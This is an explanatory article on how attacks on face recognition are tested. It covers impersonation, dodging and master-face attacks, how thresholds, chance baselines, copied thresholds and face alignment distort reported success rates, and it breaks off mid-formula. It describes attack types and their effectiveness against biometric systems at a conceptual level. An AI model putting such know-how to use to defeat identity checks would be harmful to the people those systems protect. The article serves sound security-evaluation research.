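# Testing attacks on face recognition: how test set size, choice of data and the age of the recognition model affect security conclusions

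## How face recognition decides and how attacks on it are tested

Face recognition automatically compares face images to find out whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, airports to check travellers against their passports, and banks to approve payments. Neural networks have done the comparing since the mid-2010s, but a person who slightly alters a photograph, or wears specially printed glasses or a sticker, can sometimes pass for someone else or go unrecognised. Researchers measure this weakness by running attacks on a sample of faces and counting how many succeed. The count depends on the attack, whose faces are in the sample, which network is the target and how strict its settings are, so the success rate of the same attack can vary widely between tests.

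### From photograph to decision

Suppose a customer logs in to a bank account with a phone camera. When the customer enrolled, the bank photographed their face and stored a compact numerical description of it, called a template in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025). At login, the phone takes a new picture, and software must convert it into the same kind of description before comparing the two.

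Before recognition, a detector finds the face in the image, and a second routine locates five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until the landmarks sit at fixed positions, and crops away the rest. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, describe this as the normal sequence in deployed systems. The network often receives a square of only 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, Google's 2015 model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two thirds of its errors.

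The recognition model, a neural network, then converts the prepared image into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Features such as the width of the nose and the shape of the jaw are spread across the whole list rather than stored in single numbers. Software usually scales each embedding to length one and compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. This score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the score between the login picture and the stored template reaches a preset threshold, the bank lets the customer in.

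*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) defines two error rates. A genuine comparison pairs two images of one person, and an impostor comparison pairs images of two different people. The false match rate (FMR), which some papers call the false accept rate, is the share of impostor comparisons that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that score below it.

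With invented figures, a test of 100,000 impostor comparisons and 1,000 genuine ones might come out like this:

| Threshold | Impostor comparisons accepted | FMR | Genuine comparisons rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.30 | 100 | 0.1% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 0.01% | 60 | 6% |

Each step down the table rejects nine tenths of the remaining impostors, but also rejects more real customers. An attacker's doctored photograph that scores 0.35 against the victim's template succeeds in the first two rows and fails in the third, even though the photograph and the network are the same.

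Operators normally choose a false match rate they can tolerate, rank the impostor scores from highest to lowest, and set the threshold so that only the tolerated share of scores lies at or above it. With 100,000 comparisons and a target of 0.01%, the threshold is the tenth-highest impostor score. According to Dai and colleagues, researchers most often report results on the public benchmark IJB-C at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses one in a million for its visa and border tests. At such low rates, a few unusually similar pairs determine the threshold applied to everyone.

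A false match rate is an average over particular pairs of people, and it can be badly wrong for other pairs. Identical twins are the extreme case. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 NIST evaluation that set thresholds on unrelated people so that one impostor comparison in 10,000 would pass. At those thresholds, most algorithms accepted one twin as the other 98 to 99% of the time, and the best algorithm did so in 47.5% of comparisons.

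The bank login is a case of verification, a one-to-one comparison against a claimed identity. Identification is a one-to-many search through a gallery of enrolled people, and each extra person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. At an FMR of one in a million, a search through a million strangers produces about one false match on average, so large searches may need an FMR of one in 100 million or lower. Accuracy also falls as the gallery grows. When Kim and colleagues enlarged a surveillance gallery from 202 people to 10,202, the share of searches that ranked the right person first dropped from 62.0% to 48.4%. An attack result for a phone unlock therefore does not carry over to a police search, or vice versa.

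### Kinds of attack

In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to be accepted as someone else, so the score against that person must rise above the threshold. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to prevent a person from being recognised, so the score must fall below it. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Most impersonation attacks target a specific person, but some do not, such as those using a master face, an image made to match as many different people as possible. Researchers measure a master face by its coverage, the share of images or people in a dataset that it matches. A zero-effort impostor, by contrast, presents an ordinary face that is not the enrolled person's and is accepted only by chance, at the false match rate.

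Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network, including its internal values, and can calculate which pixel changes would move the score most. A transfer attack does this calculation on a different network, the surrogate, and relies on the result also fooling the target. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) ranks transfer between networks of the same design trained on different data as easier than transfer between networks of different designs. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends images to the target and adjusts them based on its answers. The literature often calls both transfer and query-based attacks "black-box", but limiting login attempts can stop an attacker who needs thousands of queries, while it does little against one who arrives with a finished image.

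Attacks can also be divided into digital ones, which change the pixels of a picture after the camera has taken it, and physical ones, which change what the camera captures. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 papers on physical attacks. The usual measure for both kinds is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried.

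### What an attack test has to fix in advance

That fraction depends on the researcher's choices: which people to attack, which photographs represent them, which recognition model and threshold to use, how to prepare the images, how much the attacker knows and how many attempts count.

A single percentage can depend on many choices, as one experiment by Parlayıcı and colleagues shows. They study dodging as a means of privacy, in which people alter their own photographs before posting them so that face search engines cannot link the pictures to them. The main sample is 1,000 portraits from a public collection called FFHQ. The attacker has three of four well-known recognition models and tests the altered photographs on the fourth. The researchers repeat this with each model as the fourth and average the results. An altered photograph counts as protected if its similarity to the same person's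 unaltered photograph falls below the threshold, or if the detector finds no face.

Each part of this test setup can be varied. Here the reference image is the same photograph that the attacker altered, so the similarity starts at 1 and the attack has to lower it from there. A real database would more likely hold a different photograph of the person, which would give a lower starting similarity, and the researchers test that case separately. Building and testing an attack on the same model gives a white-box result, which is weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a system whose network the attacker has never seen. Results on one collection of faces may also not carry over to others, so a cross-dataset test uses faces from a different collection than the one used to build the attack.

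An attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts the system allows, which is easy to overlook. If one attempt in ten succeeds and a login screen allows three, the chance is about 27%, assuming the attempts are independent (three versions of the same doctored face probably are not). A paper can report the share of images that worked or the share of people against whom at least one image worked, and the second figure can be much larger.

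### The recognition models

The choice of target model matters because face recognition models have changed a good deal, while attack research has tended to stay with older ones. Wang and colleagues say that security studies lag, and the physical attacks in their survey mostly target classic models.

Vakhshiteh and colleagues list dlib, an open-source software library with a face recognition model, among the usual targets in their survey, and cite a 2018 version. FaceNet dates from 2015. Its designers trained it on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted the network until the matching pair lay closer together than the mismatched pair. Most triplets picked at random are too easy to teach the network anything, so this method requires a laborious search for hard ones.

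Face recognition turned to margin-based training with SphereFace (2017). The network learns by sorting photographs into the identities of its training set. It scores a photograph against each identity by the angle θ between the photograph's embedding and that identity's own direction. In the plain version, the score for the correct identity is proportional to cos θ. ArcFace, which appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in 2019, replaces cos θ in that score with cos(θ + m) during training only, where the margin m is typically 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. In plain training, a photograph 40 degrees from its own identity and 60 degrees from a rival already counts as correct, since cos 40° is 0.77 and cos 60° is 0.50. With the margin, it scores as if it were 69 degrees from its own identity. That gives 0.36, which is below the rival's 0.50, so training keeps moving the embedding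 closer to the correct direction. Photographs of one person end up in a tighter cluster, with wider gaps between people.

Later methods varied the margin. MagFace (2021) ties it to image quality, ElasticFace (a 2021 preprint, published in 2022) draws it at random, and AdaFace (2022) relaxes it for pictures too poor to recognise. Training collections also grew, from half a million images in 2014 to 42 million in 2021. Kim and colleagues tabulate the effect on IJB-C at an FMR of 0.01%. An ArcFace network trained on 5.8 million images rejects 3.97% of genuine comparisons, while the best network in their table rejects 2.01%. That network is a transformer, a newer type, trained on the 42 million images with a 2023 method called UniTSFace. The best systems in NIST's tests typically come from companies, which do not publish their networks.

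ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace are training methods, and networks named after the same method may have been trained on quite different photographs. Describing an attack as "on ArcFace" therefore doesn't identify the network that was attacked.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

The most common source of faces for attack tests is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. Of the papers in the review by Wang and colleagues, 19 used LFW and 11 used the next most common source, a celebrity collection called CelebA. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, describes 13,233 images of 5,749 people, drawn from news articles on the web. Of those people, 4,069 have only one picture. An older face detector selected the images, so side views are rare.

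The standard LFW test uses 6,000 pairs of images, half genuine and half impostor, split into ten equal parts. Researchers choose the threshold that classifies nine parts best, apply it to the tenth, repeat this for each part and report the average accuracy. The test was hard when it was new, but by 2015 the best methods had little room left to improve. *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) lists 93.0% for a method from before deep learning, 97.35% for Facebook's DeepFace and 99.63% for FaceNet with alignment. *DeepID3* (2015) found that a much deeper network did no better than its predecessor. Both reached 99.52% once the researchers had corrected three wrong labels.

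Scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) are now too close together to mean much. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained fifteen models, using five methods on three training collections, and all scored between 99.73% and 99.82% on LFW. On 6,000 pairs, that is the difference between 16 mistakes and 11. Some of those mistakes are probably due to wrong labels. LFW's makers acknowledge on its home page that six pairs labeled as the same person show two different people, although their list contains seven. They leave the errors in so that new scores stay comparable with old ones.

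The models differ more on harder pairs. When Wu and colleagues ran the same fifteen models on pairs that included identical twins, accuracy ranged from 65.73% to 84.67%. Their three ArcFace networks, which differ only in training dataset, scored 99.80%, 99.77% and 99.82% on LFW, but 68.55%, 71.70% and 84.67% on the pairs that included twins.

A second problem for security work would remain even if LFW were harder. LFW's accuracy score gives equal weight to false matches and false non-matches. In the invented table above, a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs would give 99.25% accuracy at a threshold of 0.20 and 97.0% at 0.40, so the LFW procedure would favour the setting that admits one impostor in a hundred, which no bank would choose. LFW's creators also warn on its home page that the collection has very few children, relatively few women and hardly any members of many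 ethnic groups, and that they published it to support research, not to vet commercial products.

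## Attack success compared with chance

An attack's success rate includes successes that would have happened by chance. A zero-effort impostor is already accepted at the false match rate, so an attack is evidence against a system only to the extent that its success rate is higher. In tests reported by Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, one group of published master faces matched between 2.96% and 8.94% of the photographs. The threshold had a false match rate of about 10%, so an ordinary stranger's face would have matched about 10% of them. These master faces therefore did worse than chance, although their match rates alone would suggest a serious breach.

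### Chance over several attempts

A single attempt with a stranger's face fails with probability 1 − FMR. If the attempts are independent, all Q of them fail with probability (1 − FMR)^Q, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − FMR)^Q

When this is small, it is roughly Q × FMR. The table gives exact values for several cases. It includes nine attempts because Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, built their master faces in sets of nine.

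| Attempts | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 31% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 71% |

At an FMR of 4%, multiplying by nine would give 36%, which is too high because it counts an attacker who succeeds twice as two attackers. An actual FMR of 4% is plausible, because Parlayıcı and colleagues measured 2.3 to 5.4% at thresholds that earlier papers had assumed would give 1%.

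Suppose that 40% of attackers get in within nine attempts. At an FMR of 0.1%, nearly all of that success is due to the attack. At an FMR of 4%, 31% of attackers would have got in by chance, so the attack adds only 9 percentage points, or about 13% of the 69% who would otherwise have failed.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Nine photographs of the same stranger tend to succeed or fail together, so the last eight add little. People also differ in how easy they are to impersonate. Biometrics researchers call the easy targets "lambs", and an attacker who has failed eight times is probably not facing one, so a ninth attempt is less likely to succeed. Both effects push the real chance level below the formula's value. An attacker who deliberately picks nine very different faces could do slightly better than the formula, but never better than Q × FMR, however the attempts depend on each other.

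Measuring the baseline is safer than calculating it, and can be done by running ordinary faces against the same model at the same threshold and with the same number of attempts. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, using randomly chosen faces against an ElasticFace network. With 30 attempts at an FMR of 0.1%, the faces matched 3.09% of the people in LFW, close to the predicted 3%. With five attempts at an FMR of 0.001%, they matched 0.008%, above the predicted maximum of 0.005%. The real FMR for these faces must therefore have been higher than the nominal one, and a baseline taken from the formula can be off by half or more at such strict thresholds.

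Their attack results also show that the percentage alone can mislead. With 30 attempts at an FMR of 0.1%, their master faces matched 12.13% of LFW, about four times the measured chance level. With five attempts at an FMR of 0.01%, they matched only 0.44%, but that was eight times the chance level of 0.054%.

### What the usual measures count

In an impersonation attack, the doctored image has to match the victim's reference image. The success rate expected by chance is the false match rate (FMR) for one attempt. A better baseline is the rate at which the same attackers' unaltered photographs match the same victims.

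In dodging, the image must not match the attacker's own reference image. When the reference is a different photograph, the chance level is the false non-match rate rather than the FMR, because systems fail to recognise some people even in unaltered photographs. This rate was 2% at a threshold of 0.30 in the invented example earlier. When the reference is the same photograph that the attacker altered, the chance level is zero, because an unaltered copy matches itself perfectly. At that threshold, a dodging rate of 5% is therefore 3 percentage points above chance in the first set-up and 5 points above in the second.

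Researchers calculate the coverage of master faces in three ways. Terhörst and colleagues define sample coverage as the share of images in a collection that a master face matches, averaged over the master faces tested. Identity coverage is the share of people with at least one matched image, averaged in the same way. Shmelkin and colleagues use mean set coverage, for which they keep one image per person and divide the number of wrongly accepted people by the number of people in the collection.

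The three coverage measures can differ widely for the same face. In an invented collection of 100 people, ten celebrities have 50 images each and the other 90 people have one each, for a total of 590 images. A master face matches half the images of four celebrities and the single images of five other people. Its sample coverage is 105 out of 590, or 18%, and its identity coverage is nine out of 100, or 9%. Its mean set coverage depends on which celebrity photographs the researchers keep, and averages 7%.

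Identity coverage also has a chance level, which rises with the number of images per person because each extra image is another opportunity for a false match. At an FMR of 0.1%, a stranger's face matches a person with one image 0.1% of the time, and a person with 14 images up to 1.4% of the time. LFW has a little over two images per person. ColorFERET, another collection that Terhörst and colleagues used, has about 14, so an attack with the same identity coverage on both would not be equally dangerous on both.

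The average coverage of single master faces can't be compared directly with the total coverage of a set either. If nine master faces each match a different 5% of people, their average coverage is 5%, but together they cover 45%. A master face with 5% coverage and a targeted attack with a 5% success rate both have a one in twenty chance against a given person, but they are not equivalent, because the targeted attack requires a photograph of the victim and the master face does not.

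### How success falls as the threshold tightens

An attack's success rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, and readers often need to know the rate at a different one. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened the false match rate required in its identity guidelines from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If a paper reports attack success only at the looser setting, readers can't tell how well the attack would work at the stricter one.

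Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, report the same attacks at three settings. They study software that anonymises pictures by replacing each face with a synthetic one. The software uses an ArcFace network to identify the face it is replacing, and the attacker alters the picture beforehand so that some of the true identity survives. The attack succeeds if a recognition model still matches the anonymised face to the original person. The researchers built ten kinds of alteration on each of several surrogate models and tested the results with six recognition models. The table gives averages over all the alterations and recognition models.

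| Surrogate | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (the network inside the software) | 20.09% | 14.71% | 7.26% |
| CosFace (a similar margin-based model) | 8.49% | 4.90% | 1.44% |
| FaceNet | 1.74% | 0.69% | 0.19% |
| No attack | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.00% |

From the loosest setting (an FMR of 0.1%) to the strictest (0.001%), success with the CosFace surrogate falls by a factor of six, while white-box success falls by a factor of less than three. The threshold therefore also changes how much an attacker seems to gain from having the target's own network. White-box attacks succeed a little over twice as often as attacks with the surrogate at 0.1%, and five times as often at 0.001%.

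A stricter threshold lets fewer attacks succeed, but it reduces accidental matches even faster. The CosFace attacks produce matches about 50 times as often as chance at the loosest threshold and more than 100 times as often at the middle one. Because a stricter threshold removes most of the accidental matches, those that remain are better evidence that the attack works.

The averages hide large differences between the judges. With CosFace as surrogate, success across the three settings falls from 10.52% to 3.01% as judged by ElasticFace, and from 5.31% to 0.01% as judged by FaceNet. Rosberg and colleagues set the thresholds on one collection, VGGFace2, and tested on another, FaceForensics++, so the real false match rates may differ from the nominal ones.

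The MagFace results show why such a table needs a no-attack row. At an FMR of 0.01%, MagFace matched 3.74% of the faces that nobody had attacked. After the researchers had retrained the software's ArcFace network to resist attacks, MagFace matched only 2.2 to 3.0% of the attacked faces, depending on the surrogate. Without the no-attack row, these matches would look like evidence that the attack survives the defence.

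### Impersonation does not guarantee dodging

An attacker who successfully impersonates another person may still be recognized as themselves, because a face recognition system compares an image with each enrolled person separately, and one image can match more than one of them.

A cosine threshold of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and the embeddings of two unrelated people are typically at roughly right angles. Suppose an attacker doctors a photograph so that its embedding moves along the shortest path from the attacker's embedding towards the victim's. After about 17 degrees, it is within 73 degrees of the victim's embedding, and the system accepts the photograph as the victim. The photograph still matches the attacker until its embedding has moved about 73 degrees, so between those two points it matches both people.

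Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested how often this happens. They altered attackers' photographs from LFW to resemble chosen victims, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and set the thresholds to give an FMR of 0.1% on the whole of LFW. In one experiment the surrogate was MobileFace, a compact network, and the other targets were FaceNet and a much deeper network called IR152. Impersonation succeeded 25.6% of the time on average against these two targets. The same kind of image dodged a match with the attacker in 18.2% of cases on FaceNet and 2.2% on IR152. Even if every image that dodged also impersonated, only about two in five of the successful impersonations could also have dodged.

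On MobileFace, dodging succeeded for 99.2% of the images. A white-box attack can move an image's embedding almost all the way to the victim's, but on an unfamiliar network the same image's embedding moves only part of the way. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for all seven existing attacks they tried on LFW, with three different surrogates. Dodging succeeded at least 52.4% of the time on the surrogate and at most 18.2% of the time on another network. Their own method, which reserves part of the alteration for dodging, raised the dodging rates in the MobileFace experiment to 32.5% on FaceNet and 5.4% on IR152 without reducing impersonation success.

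*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports that impersonation was generally harder than dodging in tests with printed stickers. One sticker cut a wearer's similarity to their own reference image from 0.91 to 0.27. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, but those stickers were designed for dodging, which can move the embedding in any direction, whereas impersonation requires one particular direction. Zhou and colleagues measured dodging as a by-product of impersonation, which is a harder way to achieve it. A wanted person trying to pass a border check under another name needs both at once, so a test of that threat should count the images that achieve both.

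### Small rates and large databases

An attack's success rate can be well above chance and still be very low. In the example from Paik and colleagues, an attacker with five attempts succeeds against 0.44% of people, compared with 0.054% by chance. For the owner of a phone that locks after five tries, this is a small risk.

The objection is much weaker when the attacker doesn't care whom they impersonate. Let ρ be the probability that at least one of the attacker's images matches a randomly chosen enrolled person. If a door opens for any of N enrolled people, the attacker fails only if the images match none of them, so the probability of getting in is

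1 − (1 − ρ)^N

With 1,000 people enrolled, the risk is 39% when ρ is 0.05% (roughly chance in this example) and 98% when ρ is 0.4% (roughly the attack). If the operator tolerates a 1% risk, the same formula gives an enrolment limit of about 20 people at the chance rate and two at the attack rate.

A threshold that lets strangers in 39% of the time is too loose for a door serving 1,000 people. At the stricter FMR of 0.001%, Paik and colleagues measured match rates of 0.008% by chance and 0.076% with the attack. With 1,000 people enrolled, these rates give an 8% and a 53% chance of getting in. The gap is still wide, although the 0.076% is based on at most ten matched photographs. An attacker could also target separate accounts. Trying the same five images on each of 1,000 accounts would open about four on average, compared with one account in every two such campaigns by chance.

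These calculations assume that the enrolled people are independent draws from one population and that ρ is the same for every attacker, but ρ varies between ordinary faces. If one stranger in ten matched 0.5% of people and the other nine matched nobody, the average ρ would still be 0.05%, but a stranger's chance of getting through a door with 1,000 enrolled people would be about 10%, instead of the 39% given by the formula. The formula can therefore overstate the success rate expected by chance and understate an attack's advantage.

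The chance of a false match also depends on who is enrolled. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* replaces the single FMR with a separate rate for each pairing of demographic groups, because false matches are often more common within a group than between groups. Suppose a face falsely matches 0.1% of people in its own group and 0.001% of everyone else. In a database of 1,000 people, the probability of at least one false match is 59% if 900 of them belong to that group, and 10% if 100 do.

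Larger databases also contain closer lookalikes. Research reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) found that as the number of enrolled people grows, wrong candidates score higher while genuine matches score much the same. This is expected if the software compares the face with each enrolled person separately, as most search algorithms do. According to NIST, a significant minority work differently, and some adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate constant as the database grows. The formula does not apply to those algorithms, so researchers have to run searches to measure the rate.

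## Thresholds and image preparation copied from earlier papers

To compare an attack with chance, researchers need to know the actual false match rate at their threshold. Many papers on protecting photographs from face search copy their thresholds from earlier work without checking that rate, and most skip the face alignment that deployed systems perform. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect of both shortcuts by rescoring the same altered photographs with new thresholds and with aligned faces.

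### Where the thresholds came from

The researchers examined how success was originally measured for thirteen protection methods published between 2021 and 2026. They read the released code wherever they could. Three methods came without evaluation code, so they relied on the attack code for two and the paper for the third.

Only TIP-IM, from 2021, finds the facial landmarks and aligns the face before scoring it. Six methods shrink the whole photograph to the size the recognition model expects, and four crop it to the detector's box without aligning the face. Adv-Makeup, also from 2021, uses whole images from an already aligned collection, and the last method's image preparation is undocumented. Among methods published after 2021, the researchers found none that aligns faces in the evaluations they could read.

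Ten of the thirteen nevertheless use the same four thresholds, one for each of the recognition models IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. The earliest copy that the researchers could date is in Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021. The code of seven later methods contains the same numbers to six decimal places, and two more papers quote them. None of these papers explains how the thresholds were set.

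Papers that state the same false match rate (FMR) can still report very different results for the same attack. In *Protecting Facial Privacy*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced AMT-GAN, which alters a face by adding make-up copied from another photograph. They report that, at a stated FMR of 1%, FaceNet matched 16.62% of the altered faces from the CelebA-HQ collection to the target person. For the same attack, model, collection and stated FMR, *Adv-CPG* (2025) reports 4.87% and *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) reports 47.10%. The choice of target people may explain part of the spread, since Hu and colleagues used only four. *DiffAM* (2024) also reports 16.62%, but its figures for AMT-GAN are identical to the original ones, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

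### Why a threshold cannot simply be copied

Researchers derive the threshold from impostor scores, so anything that shifts those scores also shifts the correct threshold. Whole photographs of different people share framing and background, so a recognition model gives pairs of them higher similarity scores than pairs of tightly aligned faces. A threshold that suits aligned faces is therefore too low for whole photographs.

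Parlayıcı and colleagues measured new thresholds by comparing each of 500 unaltered FFHQ portraits with all the others. This gives 124,750 pairs but far fewer independent observations, because each portrait appears in 499 pairs.

| Model | Inherited threshold | Correct for aligned faces | Correct for whole images | Actual FMR of inherited threshold, aligned | Actual FMR of inherited threshold, whole |
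|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The copied thresholds fit aligned faces better than whole images, as expected if they came from a project that used aligned photographs. At its copied threshold, however, FaceNet accepts twice the stated share of strangers even on aligned faces, so image preparation explains little of its error.

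FFHQ pictures are not labelled by person, so a few of these impostor pairs could show the same person. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on CelebA-HQ with one photograph of each of 500 named people. The inherited thresholds accepted 1.5 to 8.9% of impostor pairs on whole images and 0.5 to 2.0% on aligned faces. The difference was clear for three models and within the margin of error for FaceNet.

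Signs of the problem were published as early as 2022, when Hu and colleagues reported results for unaltered photographs. On CelebA-HQ, these photographs matched the target person 1.08% of the time on FaceNet and 12.68% of the time on MobileFace, at thresholds that should have allowed 1%. The test used only four target people, so one who was easy to impersonate could have inflated the rate. But *Adv-CPG* reports similar rates of 1.06% on FaceNet and 13.27% on MobileFace, and the new measurement on named people gave 1.54% and 8.87% on the same models.

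### One error, opposite effects

A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder. On whole images, the correct threshold for IRSE50 is 0.311, but the one copied from earlier papers is 0.241. Suppose an altered photograph scores 0.28 against the person it imitates. The impersonation has failed, but with the copied threshold it counts as a success. If the photograph instead scores 0.28 against the person it actually shows, a successful dodge counts as a failure.

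To measure the effect on impersonation, Parlayıcı and colleagues ran two published methods and scored the whole images with both sets of thresholds. AMT-GAN's success fell from 30.2% with the inherited thresholds to 14.1% with thresholds that accept 1% of strangers, and DiffAM's fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. Relative to chance, however, AMT-GAN did better with the 1% thresholds. The inherited thresholds accept about 3 to 5% of strangers on average, so 30.2% is roughly six to nine times chance, while 14.1% is about fourteen times.

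Both results come from the researchers' own runs, where success rates were well below the published ones even before the correction. On CelebA-HQ, the original papers report average success rates of 44.9% for AMT-GAN and 75.8% for DiffAM across the four models. The comparison therefore shows the size of the threshold error but not what the published figures would be after correction.

To investigate the gap for DiffAM, the researchers ran its own scoring code on the same images. It gave 30.8%, so the gap arose in generating the images, not in scoring them. The published figure averages five make-up styles, while the released software uses one by default. Trying all five on one target person raised the average only from 33.8% to 40.0%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Individual styles ranged from 33.8% to 52.8%, whereas *DiffAM* reports a narrower range of 76.0% to 79.1% across five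 styles.

### What alignment does to an altered photograph

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the second shortcut mainly on dodging. They scored altered versions of 1,000 FFHQ portraits twice, once as whole images and once after detection, alignment and cropping. They used a separate, correctly measured threshold for each kind of preparation.

MI-FGSM, a standard attack from 2018, changes pixels all over the picture by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Its success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, or 30.5 points before rounding. SSM-Attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only 6.9 points from 92.9%. The researchers developed SSM-Attack themselves and had previously tested it with whole images and the inherited thresholds, so the correction lowers their own results too. Because that drop is small, the evidence against whole-image testing comes mainly from MI-FGSM.

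An obvious explanation would be that cropping throws away some of the altered pixels. To check, the researchers added the steps of a real system one at a time on 300 portraits and recorded how each changed the success rate, in percentage points:

| Step added | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling at the aligned scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
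| Landmarks found on the altered picture | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Adding the steps in another order could divide the loss differently, but resampling accounts for most of it here. Whole-image testing shrinks the full 256-pixel width of the portrait to 112 pixels, while alignment shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to the same 112. Alignment therefore makes the face 1.28 times larger, and the software samples the altered pixels at different points from those the attack was designed for. The last step helps the attack because the alteration also moves the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels, and the recognition model performs less well on a slightly misaligned face.

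In a further test, the researchers kept the scale and crop the same but moved the sampling points by half a pixel of the small image, just over one pixel of the original. MI-FGSM's success against IR152 fell from 66.0% to 10.5%, while SSM-Attack lost at most 3.5 points on any model. MI-FGSM produces a fine pattern that works only if the software samples it at exactly the expected points. SSM-Attack's coarser pattern still works after the shift but is less effective when the size of the face changes. Its success against IR152 fell from 95.3% at the expected size to 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger.

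The half-pixel shift reduced MI-FGSM's score on FaceNet by only 11 points. FaceNet takes images 160 pixels wide and the other three models take 112, so FaceNet was already sampling the pattern at different positions before the shift. When a surrogate and a target have the same input size, some of the apparent transfer between them may come from sampling the pattern at the same positions.

Whole-image testing can also make an attack look weaker than it is. TIP-IM calculates its changes on an aligned face and then pastes them back into the photograph. As the researchers had predicted, its success rate was higher on aligned faces, rising from 17.8% to 42.9%. Among four methods compared, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points in whole-image testing but fell within the range of the other three in aligned testing. Readers therefore can't correct the published figures by subtracting a standard amount from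 each.

In a security assessment, a low success rate on aligned faces may only mean that the attack was built for the wrong image preparation. When the researchers included alignment when calculating the attack, MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned faces rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and SSM-Attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. LowKey, a privacy tool from 2021, had already accounted for alignment in this way.

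The loss persists when the reference is a different photograph of the person. The researchers checked this with 142 people from CelebA-HQ, each with one to nine other photographs. MI-FGSM still lost 27.5 points, compared with 37.5 when the reference was the original photograph.

The evidence does not extend to impersonation. With correct thresholds, alignment lowered AMT-GAN's success rate by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points, almost entirely because of MobileFace. The main problem with published impersonation results is therefore the threshold.

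### A measure that does not depend on the threshold

A fall in the success rate is a poor measure of how much alignment weakens an attack. The researchers ran MI-FGSM on 300 portraits with increasingly large pixel changes and compared whole-image with aligned scoring each time:

| Largest pixel change | Success on whole images | Loss after alignment | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | −0.030 |
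| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 points | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 points | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 points | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | −0.028 |

The loss in attack success after alignment varies by a factor of 8.2 with the size of the changes, although the similarity scores shift by nearly the same amount throughout. The loss is small for the smallest changes because the attack hardly works even before alignment. It is also small for the largest changes, since most photographs score so far below the threshold that they stay below it after alignment.

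The last column gives that shift directly. To derive it, let τ be the threshold and s the similarity between the altered photograph and its original, with the subscripts w for whole images and a for aligned faces. A dodge succeeds when the margin τ − s is positive. Alignment changes the margin by

(τₐ − sₐ) − (τ_w − s_w)

An unaltered photograph matches itself perfectly under both preparations, so both similarities are 1 and its margin changes by τₐ − τ_w. This part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves the paired cosine shift,

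s_w − sₐ

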